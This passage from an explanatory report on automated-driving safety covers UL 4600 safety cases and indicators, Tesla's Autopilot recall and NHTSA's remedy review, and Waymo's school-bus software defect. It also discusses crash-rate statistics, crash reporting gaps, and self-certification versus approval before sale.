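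UL 4600 is a standard for writing and assessing such arguments. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. It is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it covers a Waymo robotaxi but not Tesla's Autopilot. The same reasoning works for a Level 2 car, though. The standard lists the topics that the argument has to address, along with common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving or require any particular technology. US law does not require companies to follow it.

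The standard also asks for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The examples here are illustrative:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An alert returns the driver's attention to the road | Alerts followed by another within 30 seconds | 5 percent of alerts |
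| The software notices when it cannot see the driver | Cars reporting an attentive driver while the lamp is dead | Any |
| The car stays stopped for a loading school bus | Passes with the stop arm out | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Remote agents answer correctly | Answers that the car's later images contradict | 1 in 1,000 answers |

The San Antonio driver, who got two BlueCruise alerts in 21 seconds, would have counted towards the first indicator before he reached the stopped Honda, whereas a crash rate would have included him only after he hit it.

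Thresholds are hard to choose. Burton and McDermid point out that SOTIF, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for acceptable risk. They also use "assurance uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether a safety argument is complete and valid, and whether it stays valid as the vehicle and its surroundings change. For example, a safety case may no longer hold after a software update.

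The main objection to safety cases is that the company writes its own and has an incentive to collect favourable evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Independent assessment reduces the risk of bias if the assessor looks for evidence against each claim. Indicators also help, because the company has to state in advance what would prove its claims wrong.

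### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall (23V-838) covered about two million cars and followed an investigation in which NHTSA analysed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups: collisions with something ahead, loss of grip on slippery roads, and crashes in which the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering.

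In that last group, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

For 109 of the collisions with something ahead, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that this was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. The drivers had been satisfying Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks with permissive operation, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse.

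Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. According to a description quoted by the trade site Teslarati, the update also added checks when the driver switches on Autosteer, uses it away from controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

Four months later NHTSA opened a review, RQ24-009, of the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. Remedied cars had been in 20 crashes, and NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

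The tests included obscuring the driver-facing camera, a simple form of fault injection. With the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The new software may still do better when the camera has a clear view, but a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the lens.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
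|---|---|---|
| Hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the steering unintentionally | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes hardly changed. That would fit either a remedy that did nothing or one that reduced all three types equally, and 20 crashes are too few to tell. Crashes of these types fell from about 17 a month (216 in roughly the year to August 2023) to four or five a month after the recall. These counts are hard to compare because some cars did not yet have the update, reports were still arriving, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the remedied cars drove on Autopilot. A fair comparison needs the Autopilot miles for both periods, on similar roads.

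By the end of 2025, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 percent), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it measures only whether the remedy was installed.

Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that the agency also asked Tesla for evidence of how it had used human behaviour to test the remedy. Koopman, an informed critic, told the outlet that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible, but he was judging Tesla's motives, and the test results matter more.

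The review appears to still be open. NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September 2024 to submit the last attachments to its answers, and by early December 2026 the public record showed neither a closure nor an upgrade. Even a closure would not prove that the remedy works. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation into cars that braked suddenly for no visible reason, it stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

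### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo found the cause of its problem much faster. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then determined that they were blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes two reasonable functions that became dangerous in combination. STPA is meant to find this kind of interaction.

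| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers notice that cases are increasing and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

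Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last car's update. Waymo said no collisions had resulted. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the updates.

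On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy covering 2,895 vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed or determined what caused the later incidents.

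The remedy may have worked as Waymo intended without closing the gap. It stopped the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped", but a car can still pass a bus for other reasons, such as the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin in January 2026. The citation counts also suggest several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while the district had counted 20 by 1 December. At least eight citations therefore either had another cause or had not yet been linked to the defect by Waymo. An assessor should test whether the car stays stopped for a loading school bus, whatever might make it move.

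Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the pass and the authorities act on it. It would be better to know how many times Waymo's cars met a school bus with its stop arm out, and how many times they passed it. Waymo could probably count both from its own recordings.

### What zero injuries can show

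Serious crashes are rare, so a new system can go a long way without one whether or not it is safe. Suppose injuries happen at random at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is:

e^(−*rn*)

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives this a 5 percent chance. That means *rn* = −ln(0.05), or almost exactly 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is:

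*r* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule gives the 10 percent for the trial with 30 drivers, if each driver counts as one attempt.

Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The article was written with AI and edited by staff, so the figure is worth checking against Tesla's safety report of 21 October. If the figure is right, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3/3.11, or 0.96 per million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly one per million.

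American drivers have roughly one police-reported injury crash per two million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would cover 3.11 million miles without an injury about one time in five. Tesla's injury-free record over that distance is therefore good news but weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

| To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below | Miles needed with no such event |
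|---|---|
| 1 injury crash per million miles | 3 million |
| 1 per 2 million (roughly the US average) | 6 million |
| 1 per 10 million (five times better) | 30 million |
| 1.2 deaths per 100 million (roughly the US average) | 250 million |

A single injury raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company then needs more miles to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in 2025. At that pace, 250 million miles take nearly two and a half years, during which the software changes many times. One release introduced the school-bus defect, which lasted about two months. Waymo would have learned very little about it from total mileage, so a company also needs indicators for individual hazards.

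### Exposure and a fair baseline

A crash rate divides the number of crashes by a measure of exposure, usually miles, and both must cover the same driving. AutoGuide reports that Tesla's 3.11 million miles exclude miles driven with a safety monitor on board and miles driven by Cybercab test cars with steering wheels. Two crashes of those test cars in September 2026 caused minor injuries. Tesla can reasonably leave test cars out of a figure for driverless service, but judging how well the software drives requires both sets of numbers. Dividing the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's driverless file by 3.11 million would be wrong, because some of those crashes happened with a monitor on board.

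The right measure of exposure to a rare situation, such as meeting a school bus, is the number of encounters rather than the miles driven, because a robotaxi can drive all night without meeting one.

The baseline should be the crash rate of human drivers doing the same kind of driving. Tesla's driverless cars keep to mapped, low-speed streets in a few places, so we would learn little from comparing them with all American driving, which includes motorways and icy country roads. The comparison should match the road type, speed, time of day and weather. For a Level 2 system, the best baseline is the crash rate of the same drivers in the same model with the system off, since people who buy new cars with driver assistance differ from the average driver.

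Both sides of the comparison must also count the same kind of crash. NHTSA says that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices fired, and that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe even if they were no safer. Human crash figures can instead make robotaxis look less safe, because drivers never report many minor scrapes, while a robotaxi records all of its own.

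Even a fair average can hide a control gap. When CBS News asked about the school buses for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo answered that its cars had one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. If correct, that is a major achievement, but it doesn't show whether the cars still drive around stopped school buses.

### Feedback for companies and regulators

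A manufacturer or regulator can correct only the problems it learns about. After a crash, it needs to know which system was on, what the sensors detected, what alerts the driver got and when, what the driver did, and which software version was running. A car can send this data over a mobile network only if it has coverage and its antenna survived the crash. NHTSA found that Tesla's automatic reports had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

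In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports under a Standing General Order first issued in 2021. The order covers crashes involving driverless vehicles and Level 2 cars whose system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. After one of its cars hit the child in Santa Monica, Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

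The order has made many crashes visible that would otherwise have looked ordinary. In April 2025, a 2024 Tesla Model Y ran off an interstate in Missouri and hit a guardrail, killing its driver. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla states that its system was engaged and the car was traveling at 73 mph. Tesla redacted the crash description and the field showing whether the system was within its operating domain. The published record does not establish that the system caused the crash or that the recall covered this car.

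That case illustrates one gap in the order. NHTSA can read the full text, but outside researchers can't. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, though it is hard to see why the type of road should be one. There are other gaps:

- **Unknown crashes.** A company cannot report a crash that it never hears about.
- **No mileage.** The order collects crashes but not the miles needed to turn them into rates.
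- **No near misses.** A robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed, so the order does not require a report.

In Austin, the school district provided the missing feedback. It recorded the incidents, and on 20 November 2025 it asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children get on and off buses. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused. In control terms, the district had good feedback but no power to command Waymo. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had that power over Cruise in 2023, when it suspended the company's driverless permits.

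The district asked Waymo only to pause service for several hours a day until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo had an argument for continuing, because if its cars really have fewer injury crashes, replacing them with human drivers during those hours could cause more harm than it prevents. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. But Waymo could have partly met the request by routing its cars away from bus stops at those times.

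An assessor should ask who can halt or restrict a service, on what evidence, and how quickly. Whoever has that authority should not have to meet a growth target, and the trigger should be in writing before anything goes wrong. A good trigger is a safety performance indicator crossing its threshold. The operator can respond by restricting the service to lower speeds or fewer streets while engineers look for the cause.

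### Self-certification and approval before sale

The Cybercab is a recent example of American self-certification. Tesla certified that the car meets all the federal standards that apply to it, and put the first ones into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, when passengers were already riding in the cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certificate and how far it depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car with no pedals or steering wheel. Zoox had asked for an exemption instead. The audit is not a finding against Tesla.

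The federal standards also leave out most of what matters for a control gap. They cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests whether software can drive safely in traffic.

Under the UN system, countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals. The June 2026 regulation on automated driving systems extends approval to driving software and requires a safety case as well as the audits and reporting described earlier. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. New UN regulations take effect only after member countries have had six months to object, so this one will probably take effect in early 2027.

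The UN forum also drafted a version for countries that do not use type approval, including the United States. A country that votes for it must consider making it national law but does not have to adopt it.

The case for self-certification is that it keeps responsibility with the company that knows the system best. A manufacturer can't defend a bad design by pointing to an official approval, and it can release improvements without waiting for an authority that may lack the expertise to judge them. Waymo, for example, updated its whole fleet within three weeks of deciding to deploy its urgent fix. A slow approval process could have left the faulty software on the road longer.

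Approval before sale lets an independent authority examine the manufacturer's safety case before the public is exposed to the risk. NHTSA investigated for more than two years and reviewed 956 crashes before concluding that Autopilot's checks were too weak for what the system allowed. An approval authority could have asked before sale for evidence that drivers would keep watching the road, though it might not have done so. Approval can also be evaded, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars passed in Europe with software that recognised the emissions test, and a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to approach.

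The argument for prior approval is stronger for control gaps where a human is the backup, because decades of research already predict how that human will behave, and a trial can test the prediction before release. One-time approval is much less effective against a defect like Waymo's, which arrived in an update to cars already in service. The authority would also have to review significant updates, but let urgent safety fixes go out first and examine them afterwards.
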